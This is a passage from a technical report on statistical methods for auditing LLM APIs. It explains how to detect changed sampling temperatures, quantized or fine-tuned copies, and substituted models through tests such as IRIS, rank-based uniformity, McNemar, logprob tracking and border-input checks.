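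The experiments in *API-TAIL* support this. The company that ran them adapted Model Equality Testing to accept 16 or more legitimate configurations of the claimed model, and gave it 200 requests. The test never detected a substitute that answered 10% of the requests. Nor did an adapted version of the rank test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). In a separate check with ten answers per prompt, Model Equality Testing still had zero power when the substitute answered 25% of the requests. Accepting so many configurations explains part of this failure, because it raises the threshold for a rejection. The company's own method, which requires the claimed model's weights, detected the main substitutes at the 10% rate in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and answer length.

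## Why are small temperature differences hard to detect?

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the probability of almost every token, but only slightly, and it never changes which token is most likely. The number of samples needed to detect a temperature difference grows as the inverse square of that difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many samples. A change of model is usually easier to detect because it alters the probabilities more.

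### How much one token reveals

The softmax gives token i a probability proportional to exp(b z_i), where z_i is the token's logit and b = 1/T is the inverse temperature. Changing the temperature changes b but not the logits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, which presents an audit called IRIS, calculates in an appendix how much evidence of this change is left in the text.

Let A(b) be the logarithm of Σ_j exp(b z_j), so that p_i = exp(b z_i − A(b)). To compare two inverse temperatures, b₁ and b₂, multiply each token's two probabilities, take the square root, and add the results over the vocabulary. The total is 1 if the two distributions are identical, and it shrinks as they overlap less. Minus its logarithm measures how much one draw (one sampled token) helps to separate them, and it simplifies to

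information per draw = [A(b₁) + A(b₂)] / 2 − A((b₁ + b₂) / 2)

This is the average height of A at the two ends minus its height in the middle. For a straight line the two are equal, so only the curvature of A contributes. That curvature is V, the variance of the logits when tokens are drawn with the model's own probabilities. For a small change Δb,

information per draw ≈ (Δb)² × V / 8

With n independent draws, the error rate of the best possible test falls roughly as exp(−n × information per draw). When the temperature difference is small, the information per draw is roughly proportional to (Δb)², so n has to grow as 1 / (Δb)² to keep the error rate fixed.

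The difficulty also depends on the variance V. If one token is almost certain, V is close to zero and the draw gives almost no information about the temperature. The paper estimates that V lies between about 1 and 5 for plausible next-token distributions near temperature 1.

### Two tokens with a logit gap of 1

Suppose the model has only two possible tokens, and their logits differ by 1. At temperature 0.7, the likelier token has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/0.7)), or 80.7%. At 0.8 it has 77.7%. If the two probabilities are p and q, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about

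n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

draws from each side. This is the sample-size formula from the section on differently trained models, with the variance of two independent samples in place of s².

| Temperatures | Probability of the likelier token | Draws per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 99.3% and 88.1% | 70 |
| 0.7 and 1.0 | 80.7% and 73.1% | 480 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 80.7% and 77.7% | 3,000 |
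| 1.0 and 1.1 | 73.1% and 71.3% | 9,500 |
| 0.70 and 0.71 | 80.7% and 80.4% | 250,000 |

Shrinking the temperature difference from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of samples needed to detect it by more than 80. A difference of 0.1 is also harder to detect at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.7, because detectability depends on the change in 1/T, which is roughly the change in T divided by T².

These figures are for one kind of token, with a V of only about 0.2 at temperature 1. A token with many plausible alternatives can give several times more information about the temperature, while a token in the middle of a fixed phrase gives far less.

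### The greedy limit

As both temperatures approach zero, the more likely token's probability approaches one and V approaches zero. In the example, the less likely token appears about once in 22,000 draws at temperature 0.1 and once in 485 million at 0.05. Telling those two settings apart would take tens of thousands of draws, even though one temperature is twice the other. Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie are the exception, discussed in the next section.

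Greedy decoding is easier to distinguish from sampling at an ordinary temperature, because a greedy endpoint gives the same answer every time, rounding errors aside. At temperature 0.7, the less likely token would appear at least once in 14 draws with 95% probability, so 14 identical answers are good evidence of greedy decoding. The IRIS team asked Llama 4 for 16 random bits 80 times at temperature 0 and got the same string every time. Once a tester has seen that an endpoint is greedy, any further evidence has to come from new prompts.

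### Why a change of model is easier to see

A temperature change multiplies every logit by the same factor, on every prompt. A different model has different logits, so it can swap the order of two tokens on some prompts and not others. If the logit gap in the example went from 1 to −1 at temperature 0.7, the first token's probability would fall from 81% to 19%. About seven draws per side would be enough to detect the change by the same formula, though the formula is rough for such small samples.

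The IRIS paper gives a more mathematical reason, which seems to be wrong. It argues that the evidence from a temperature change is second order (proportional to the square of the change), while a change of model can supply first-order evidence. But the derivation above applies to any small change to the logits. If token i's logit changes by d_i at temperature 1, the information per draw is about the variance of the d_i divided by 8, which is also second order. A temperature change is the case where d_i equals Δb times z_i. Models are easier to tell apart because their logits usually differ by a lot, and this advantage disappears when the differences are small. Of the 272 ordered pairs of commercial models that the team considered, 54 failed a preliminary check for detectability, and many of those were close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3.

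### What IRIS found

IRIS prompts an endpoint for something random, such as a digit, a number up to 100 or a string of 16 bits. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier trained on answers from known models scores how atypical each answer is for the claimed model, and the audit averages these scores over many queries. A small pilot run measures how quickly errors fall as the number of queries grows, so the auditor can fix that number before contacting the suspect endpoint.

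In one experiment, researchers changed one thing about an endpoint, sent 80 queries, and counted how often the audit detected the change at the 1% significance level.

| Change | Alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Neighbouring temperature | 8% |
| Distant temperature (up to 1.5 or 2.0) | 30% |
| Temperature 0 | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, minimal to high | 61% |
| Different model | 78% |

In one test, the audit couldn't reach 95% power within 256 queries when the only difference was that Qwen3 8B ran at temperature 0.9 instead of 1.0.

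The paper compares theory and experiment using the AUROC, which here is the probability that an answer from the changed endpoint looks less typical than one from the original. Guessing gives 0.5. Moving from temperature 1 to 1.5 changes b by a third, so with V between 1 and 5, each draw carries 0.014 to 0.069 units of information. The paper converts this to an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.59, close to the measured 0.58. The usual conversion for normally distributed scores gives 0.59 to 0.70, so theory and experiment agree less closely than the paper's figures suggest. IRIS's features probably miss some of the evidence.

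The team doesn't consider low sensitivity to small temperature differences a weakness. A reseller who bills by the token gains nothing from changing the temperature, so the team wants an audit to detect a switch to a cheaper model but not a change in temperature. A deployment team does need to detect temperature changes, since a wrong temperature is one of the faults SimCT was built to find.

IRIS also detects other differences in how providers serve a model. The team tested three open models on OpenRouter, asking each provider for 80 answers to each of two prompts, and could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs of providers. The exception was a pair serving Llama 3.3 70B in two different 16-bit formats. Two providers of Mistral Nemo were perfectly distinguishable even though both advertised 8-bit precision, so advertised precision can't explain all the differences. The team used the better of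 the two prompts for each pair, which makes false alarms more likely, but even the weakest of the 14 results had an AUROC of 0.67, more than three standard errors from chance. The team had no trusted copy of the models for comparison, so the audit can't show which provider in a pair is faithful.

### Long answers and short scores

A tester can get 3,000 draws from fewer than 3,000 answers, because each answer contains many tokens. For a small change in temperature, the information from successive tokens adds up. At each step, the sampled token's logit differs from the average logit by an amount that averages zero, whatever the earlier text was, so the contributions don't cancel or overlap. If a 100-token answer contains 20 real choices like the one in the example, 150 answers per side supply the 3,000 draws.

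Using the extra evidence in longer answers requires the probability of each token given the text before it, and so requires the model's weights. With text alone, longer answers help much less reliably. In the IRIS experiments, a single random string was used to distinguish three sizes of Qwen3, and accuracy was 94% for strings of 16 symbols, 100% for 32, 83% for 128 and 89% for 256.

Scoring the similarity of two answers loses information even when the answers are one token long. The next table gives the total number of answers needed from the two models for 80% power in the two-token example, when a matching pair scores 1 and any other pair scores 0.

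| What the tester compares | 0.7 against 0.8 | 0.2 against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How often each model gives the likelier token | 6,000 | 140 |
| A–A matches with B–B matches | 11,800 | 145 |
| A–A matches with A–B matches | 23,900 | 210 |

SimCT uses the design in the last row, which needs four times as many answers as a simple count to detect the small gap. Comparing A–A with B–B does better because temperature mainly affects how varied a model's answers are, and each of these two scores measures that variety directly.

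The loss is probably greater with long answers. At any ordinary temperature, two answers to an open question usually diverge within a sentence or two, and after that they share few words for reasons that have little to do with temperature. A similarity score therefore mostly reflects where the answers happened to diverge. It also gives likely and unlikely word choices the same weight, although the difference between them is what matters for detecting a change in temperature.

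### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses the claimed model's weights to keep more of this information.

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the API once.
2. Run a local copy of the claimed model 100 times on each prompt, with the same settings.
3. Score every answer by its average log-rank. For each token, the local model lists the whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and the tester takes the logarithm of the token's position in that list. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.
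4. For each prompt, find the share of local answers that score below the API's answer, adding a random fraction of any ties.
5. Test whether the 100 resulting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the API serves the same model.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the n numbers, r₁ to r_n, and measures how far they lie from evenly spaced positions:

ω² = 1 / (12n) + Σ [(2i − 1) / (2n) − r_i]²

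Suppose an API running at too high a temperature gives 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 on five prompts. Comparing these values with the evenly spaced positions 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives an ω² of about 0.51 and a p-value of about 0.03.

Log-rank suits temperature changes well because a hotter model picks low-ranked tokens more often, which raises its scores. In the two-token example, the average log-rank is the share of less likely tokens times log 2, so it keeps all the information about temperature. The same is true in the idealised case that the paper uses for its theory, where a token's probability is proportional to 1 / rank^s and temperature T changes the exponent from s to s/T. The paper proves that detecting a small shift ε in the exponent takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², the same scaling as before.

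### How well it detects changed settings

The rank test was compared with two other tests on a budget of 100 API answers. One was an MMD test that compares characters position by position, using ten prompts with ten answers each. The other was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which pools the log-rank scores from all prompts and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

The study of decoding settings used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics problems and ordinary chat requests. The default was temperature 0.5 with top-p at 1. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to p. The study varied both settings and measured the power of each test. The rank test consistently had higher power than the other two.

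Top-p can make a small temperature change much easier to detect. In the two-token example with top-p at 0.8, the likelier token reaches the limit by itself at temperature 0.7, so the other token never appears. At temperature 0.8, the likelier token has only 77.7% of the probability, so both tokens remain possible and the second appears 22% of the time. About 12 draws would then be enough to detect a change that otherwise takes 3,000. This assumes that the software applies temperature before top-p. The truncation method can also be detected. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues determined from generated text alone whether a system used top-p or top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens.

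For other kinds of change, the rank-test paper reports power averaged over the share of requests the provider might divert, from none to all. These experiments all used temperature 0.5 and answers of at most 30 tokens.

| Change | Rank test | MMD | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
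| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Hidden jailbreaking prompt, six cases | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 | 0.854–0.873 |

A test at the 5% level declares two models different about 5% of the time even when it can't detect any difference. The rank test's rate was about the same for the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, so it did not detect them. It easily detected a hidden system prompt, which changes the logits far more.

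The comparison isn't quite even. The rank test used 10,000 local answers and the MMD test only 100. The three tests also had different false alarm rates. When the team ran the same model on two types of GPU, the rank test rejected 6% to 9% of the time, the MMD test 8% to 14%, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at most 0.4%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes two independent samples, but both sets of answers came from the same prompts, which makes them more alike than independent samples would be. As a result, the test rejects too rarely, which partly explains its low power.

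The MMD test can also reject an endpoint because of a formatting difference, a weakness the rank test avoids. It rejected one provider's Mistral endpoint every time because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

### SimCT's comparison of 0.2 with 0.5

Zhao and colleagues got p-values of 0.79 and 0.82 when they compared Baichuan-13B at temperature 0.2 with the same model at 0.5. They attributed this to the subtlety of the change, but the change isn't subtle at the level of tokens. The inverse temperature falls from 5 to 2, and in the two-token example the less likely token becomes 18 times as common. About 70 draws per side would be enough to detect that, and SimCT had 414 answers.

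The number of queries probably mattered less than how many of them had more than one plausible answer. With 138 queries that all offered the choice in the example, a paired t-test on exact matches would detect the change 97% of the time. That falls to 76% if half the queries have only one plausible answer, and to 39% if four-fifths do. Just over half of SimCT's test queries were closed questions, many of which a model may answer the same way at either temperature.

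In the example, two answers match with probability 0.99 if both come from temperature 0.2, 0.79 if both come from 0.5, and 0.88 if one comes from each. SimCT's training data labelled the same-temperature pairs consistent and the mixed pairs inconsistent. Because the mixed value lies between the other two, no single cut-off on similarity can separate it from both, so the classifier could learn little from these pairs. The reference pair helps, but the scores are still insensitive to small temperature differences.

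How much the decision rule contributes to the failure to detect small temperature differences depends on what the printed p-values mean. If they were 1 minus the ordinary p-value, the observed gaps would be about 0.11 standard deviations, and detecting gaps of that size with 80% power would take 600 to 700 queries.

The whole table fits better if the test used an unstated margin, which would also change the explanation. The comparison of the model at temperature 0.2 with itself would then have fallen about 9.5 standard errors inside the margin, and its comparison with the model at 0.5 about 0.8 outside it. If the standard errors were similar, the two results were about 10 standard errors apart, and an ordinary paired t-test on the same scores would have found overwhelming evidence of a difference. With the 0.5 model as the reference, the results are only about 3 standard errors apart, so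 the evidence would be weaker but probably still significant. The scores would therefore have differed with temperature, and the p-value would have been inconclusive because the difference was about as large as the margin.

This assumes that there was a margin and that it was the same throughout. Anyone with the per-query scores could check this with a paired t-test.

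## Why are nearby checkpoints and compressed copies hard to tell apart?

Compressing a model, or training it for a few more steps, usually changes its logits only slightly. Rounding errors also change the logits slightly, even when the weights are identical. A tester who sees different answers therefore has to determine whether the model changed or rounding alone caused the difference. Accuracy benchmarks can require tens of thousands of questions to do this. Tests that use token probabilities, or prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, need far less data.

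### Why unchanged weights give different answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

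*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes from one request to the next. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and GPU software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had attributed these differences to the order in which parallel threads finish. The post quotes their explanation and rejects it, because the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row on a GPU. But changing the batch size changed the result. Multiplying one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows gave answers up to 1,669 apart, on values up to about 1.7 million. *DiFR* adds that in models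 that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, other people's requests can affect which subnetworks a token uses.

Under greedy decoding, a rounding error changes the answer only if two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. According to *DiFR*, Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers.

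Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They ran each model with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in BF16, over 90% of the answers to 500 maths problems diverged at some point. In FP32, a 32-bit format, only 2.2% did.

The same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a maths competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups in BF16, so the best and worst setups must have been at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the 500-problem set, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

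Providers can reduce this variation by using more memory or time. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Thinking Machines wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 61.5% for these routines and 34.35% for LMSYS's own version. Such routines still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this problem by restricting which arithmetic operations the hardware may use.

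### Testing for a loss of accuracy

Since some answers change anyway, Kübler and colleagues ask whether the changes make the model worse. They count flips, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In one experiment, they used 25,282 questions from six benchmarks to compare Llama 3.1 8B with a version that stored its KV cache (intermediate results for the text so far) in FP8, an 8-bit format.

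| | Compressed version right | Compressed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| **Original wrong** | 1,042 | 13,512 |

The questions on which the two agree add equally to both accuracies, so they cancel out of the difference. If b is the number of flips from right to wrong and c the number from wrong to right, the loss of accuracy is

(b − c) / N = (1,241 − 1,042) / 25,282 = 0.79 percentage points

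If the two versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least b heads:

p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With ten flips, eight of them from right to wrong, p is (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or 0.055. The table above has 2,283 flips, so a fair coin would give about 1,141 heads, with a standard deviation of 24. The observed 1,241 is more than four standard deviations higher, and p is 1.69 × 10^−5.

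This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, named after Quinn McNemar, who published a two-sided version in 1947. It is the sign-flip test from earlier in the report, applied to differences that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided version because they are looking only for losses.

Pairing by question makes the test much more sensitive. For two models that each have accuracy γ, the variance of the difference in accuracy is

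- 2γ(1 − γ) / N if each model answers its own set of questions
- (flip rate) / N if both answer the same questions

The factor of 2.2 in the first section comes from these formulas. With γ at 50% and a flip rate of 10%, the variances are 0.5 / N and 0.1 / N, and the square root of their ratio is √5, or about 2.2. For the FP8 cache, pairing cuts the standard error from 0.44 to 0.19 points. A test that ignored the pairing would have given a p-value of about 0.04 instead of 1.69 × 10^−5.

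### What compression did to accuracy

Kübler and colleagues ran the same test on many versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows some of these versions, with p-values calculated from all the benchmarks pooled together. In the table, a negative loss means a gain.

| Change | Flips | Accuracy lost, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, run again | 1.31% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, one GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | −0.01 | 0.56 |
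| 8B, different type of GPU | 2.73% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, different serving software | 2.76% | −0.08 | 0.79 |
| 8B, FP8 | 8.71% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, FP8 cache | 9.03% | 0.79 | 1.69 × 10^−5 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.63% | 1.73 | 4.8 × 10^−15 |
| 70B, FP8 cache | 4.18% | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 4.18% | 0.61 | 1.3 × 10^−5 |

The changes in the first four rows are lossless in theory, yet they flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions. When the team simply ran the model again, 328 of the 331 flips were on hard maths problems, where rounding errors have many chances to affect the answer over a long written solution.

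The number of flips is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. The 8B model had nearly as many flips in FP8 as with an FP8 cache, but in FP8 they nearly balanced out, with 1,095 answers going from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right. The two 70B versions had 848 and 847 flips, but one lost twice as much accuracy as the other.

The 95% confidence interval for FP8's effect runs from a gain of about 0.4 points to a loss of about 0.3, so a p-value of 0.60 doesn't show that FP8 is harmless.

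The test can also detect faults unrelated to compression. A 4-bit version of the 70B model appeared to lose 39 points, but a spot check with different serving software showed a much smaller drop. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the original software.

### Is a loss of 0.3 points detectable?

Kübler and colleagues write that their tests can confidently attribute even a 0.3-point loss to real degradation. The claim rests on the 70B model with an FP8 cache, and the evidence for it is weaker than that. They combine the six benchmarks (five for the 70B model) in three ways:

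- The pooled test treats all the questions as one large benchmark.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant loss and asks how often chance alone would produce one that significant somewhere.
- Fisher's method computes a p-value for each benchmark and combines them.

The three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The team flags a model if any of them is below 0.05, but running three tests can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, as the paper acknowledges. A Bonferroni correction keeps the rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, and none of the three is that low. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.005 to 0.57 points. This is moderate evidence of a loss, but its size is very uncertain.

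One result that the paper doesn't discuss passes the stricter cut-off with a smaller loss. An 8B version with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall. Its pooled p-value was 0.21, but its other two p-values were about 0.013. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 answers flipped from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. That could be real damage on one benchmark or a false alarm among the paper's many comparisons.

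The number of questions needed to detect a loss reliably follows from the earlier sample-size formula. The flip rate replaces the variance, and a one-sided test lowers the constant from 7.85 to 6.18. For 80% power at the 5% level,

N = 6.18 × (flip rate) / (loss)²

| True loss | Questions needed at 4% flips | Questions needed at 9% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,500 | 5,600 |
| 0.3 points | 27,500 | 62,000 |
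| 0.1 points | 247,000 | 556,000 |

The 70B comparison used 20,282 questions. If the true loss is 0.3 points, the pooled test would detect it about 67% of the time at the 0.05 level and 48% of the time at 0.017.

A team can save time by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, since only flips affect the result. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times at temperature 0.3 on the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, and nearly half of the questions never changed score. A trimmed set of 6,807 questions kept 89% of the flips caused by the FP8 cache and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights.

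Scoring answers on a finer scale than right or wrong also helps tell models apart. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the team graded answers by their overlap with reference answers. The sign-flip test gave a p-value of 10^−5 for the 8B model with 4-bit weights. Converting each score to pass or fail before the test raised the p-value to 0.042.

### Equal accuracy is not equal behaviour

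In 2024, Dutta and colleagues argued in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* that accuracy is a poor way to judge compressed models. As Kübler and colleagues recount, the compressed models in that study had accuracy within 2 points of the originals, but many of their answers had changed. Dutta and colleagues proposed counting these changes, called flips, and treated a flip rate of 5% or more as significant.

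Kübler and colleagues reply that 2 points is an arbitrary limit, and that a proper test often finds a significant loss well below it. They point out that flips occur even when the model has not changed. In their data, the 5% rule would flag the 8B model in FP8, where they found no loss, and miss the 70B model with 8-bit weights and activations, where the evidence of a loss is strong.

They are right that a flip rate can't show whether a model is worse. But a reference pair supplies a principled null hypothesis about flips, as it does for SimCT, so they go too far in saying that there is none. Compared with itself, the original model flipped on at most 2.76% of the questions, even on different hardware or software. The FP8 version flipped on 8.71%, nearly 30 standard errors more. It therefore behaves differently from the original, although the test found no loss of accuracy.

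Flips miss some changes too, since two different wrong answers don't count as a flip.

### Reading the probabilities directly

A tester who wants to detect any change, harmful or not, can do much better by comparing logprobs, the logarithms of token probabilities, than by counting right answers. Some APIs return logprobs for the most likely tokens. Suppose an update lowers the top token's probability from 80.7% to 77.7%. Detecting that from sampled tokens takes about 3,000 draws per side, as calculated in the previous section. With logprobs, the tester sees the value move from −0.215 to −0.252 and only has to check that the change is larger than the rounding noise.

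Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a test.

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its logprobs. Repeat to collect, for example, ten samples.
2. Do the same later, or on the other endpoint.
3. Average each token's logprob on each side, and take the mean absolute difference over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the samples between the two sides many times to get a p-value.

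TinyChange is a benchmark for measuring how small a change the test can detect. It alters a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding random noise. The fine-tuning runs last between 1 and 512 steps with one example per step, so the resulting models resemble closely spaced training checkpoints. The benchmark contains 290 altered copies of five models with up to 8 billion weights.

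The next table compares the test with Model Equality Testing and a simple accuracy check on 100 algebra questions. Here, the AUC (called AUROC in the previous section) is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. The third column gives the smallest share of removed weights that each method detected with an AUC of about 0.9.

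| Method | Average AUC | Weights removed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024 or fewer | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two AUCs overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for higher average accuracy. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices and, judging by the paper's token counts, cover only one sample per prompt each hour. Running the full ten-sample logprob test every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

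Chauvin and colleagues report that the test can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was harder for all three methods to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

The team also monitored 189 commercial endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

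Many endpoints can't be monitored this way, because only 164 of the 710 that responded on OpenRouter returned logprobs. The method also misses changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. Changing the sampling temperature wouldn't affect the logprobs, because the paper defines them at temperature 1.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

The previous section showed that low temperatures normally hide small changes, except on prompts where the top two tokens tie. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs and introduces a method, B3IT, that uses them to detect changes from text alone.

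Take a prompt with two possible tokens, the first of which has probability p at temperature T. If an update widens the logit gap between them by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ / T. The standard deviation of one draw is √(p(1 − p)), so the signal relative to the noise is

√(p(1 − p)) × δ / T

For tied tokens, p is one half and this equals δ / (2T), which grows without limit as T falls. If one token is ahead by a fixed gap g, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−g / T), which outweighs the division by T, so the signal disappears.

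The table shows how many draws per side a test needs for 80% power at the 5% level when an update widens the gap by 0.05.

| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 1.8 million |
| 0.01 | 8 | practically unlimited |

Exact ties between logits should almost never happen in theory, but limited precision makes them common. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range can round to the same value if they differ by less than that. Rounding errors then determine which token is chosen on each request. B3IT uses this variation to find border inputs. It sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer.

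The team then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. A later check samples five border inputs three times each. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in only the reference or only the check counts as a change. But if an unchanged model returns two tokens equally often for an input, all three samples will match 25% of the time. With five such inputs, the rule would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. In the experiments, the team instead measured the difference between the two sets of token frequencies for each input and averaged it across inputs.

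On TinyChange, now expanded to nine models and a wider range of changes, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Its AUC for a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Even when the team ran Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, it reached only 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Logprob tracking still did slightly better than B3IT.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five on 91. Border inputs for one endpoint were more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for another endpoint serving the same model (odds ratio 2.40), but hardly more likely for an endpoint serving a different model (1.07).

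The monitoring experiment used a separate, earlier set of 93 endpoints. Border inputs were found for 53 of these, which were then checked daily for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. The public explanation for one is that the provider Together had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-weight one. The other seven have no confirmed cause, so the experiment can't show how many alarms were correct.

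B3IT needs an endpoint that accepts very low temperatures, which rules out the recent Claude Opus models that accept only the default temperature. It would also find no border inputs at temperature 0 on a server without rounding differences, because each prompt would always get the same answer. A slightly higher temperature would avoid this problem.

Neither B3IT nor logprob tracking can distinguish a change in weights from a change in hardware. Chauvin and colleagues consider both worth reporting because either can affect reproducibility. Kübler and colleagues treat a GPU change that doesn't reduce accuracy as harmless noise.

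### Sharing the random seed

A tester with the claimed model's weights can remove most of the sampling noise instead. Software often samples a token by adding random noise to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. If the provider and the tester start from the same random seed, they add the same noise, so only differences in the logits can make them pick different tokens. In *DiFR*, over 98% of tokens matched when the provider followed the agreed setup. The test scores each mismatch by how far the total for the provider's token is below the total for the tester's token. It could detect a 4-bit copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

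With Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were also enough to detect an FP8 cache or a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The temperature change was harder to detect with Qwen3-30B when the tester accepted answers from two types of GPU as legitimate, because those answers varied more than answers from a single type. When both sides used the same type of GPU, the test worked about as well as it did for Llama.

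## Can a test show that two models are the same?

No finite number of answers can show that two models have exactly the same output distribution. The models could still differ by too little to detect, or only on prompts the tester never sent. An equivalence test can show something weaker, that the gap between the models' average scores is smaller than a limit the tester chose in advance. This limit is called the margin.

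### Why a large p-value is not evidence of sameness

An ordinary test takes "no difference" as its null hypothesis, so its p-value can be evidence against sameness but not for it, as Halsey (2025) stresses in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists. As earlier sections showed, two different models can give a large p-value if the test uses few queries. More data helps, but according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, standard tests still can't show that a difference is exactly zero.

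Some testers use a power calculation to treat a large p-value as evidence that two models are the same. If the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference that matters and didn't detect one, they conclude that no such difference exists. This was common practice in the 1980s in studies of whether a generic drug delivers the same average amount to the blood as the original. Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* that it leads to absurd results. In his example, a difference of 20 units would matter, and the difference observed in a small study is 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference isn't significant and the estimated power is above 80%, so the drugs count as equivalent. If the standard error is 2, the difference is significant, so the drugs don't count as equivalent,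 even though this result is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

### Two one-sided tests

The method that Schuirmann recommended reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin m, in one direction or the other. The tester splits this into two parts and tests each with an ordinary one-sided t-test:

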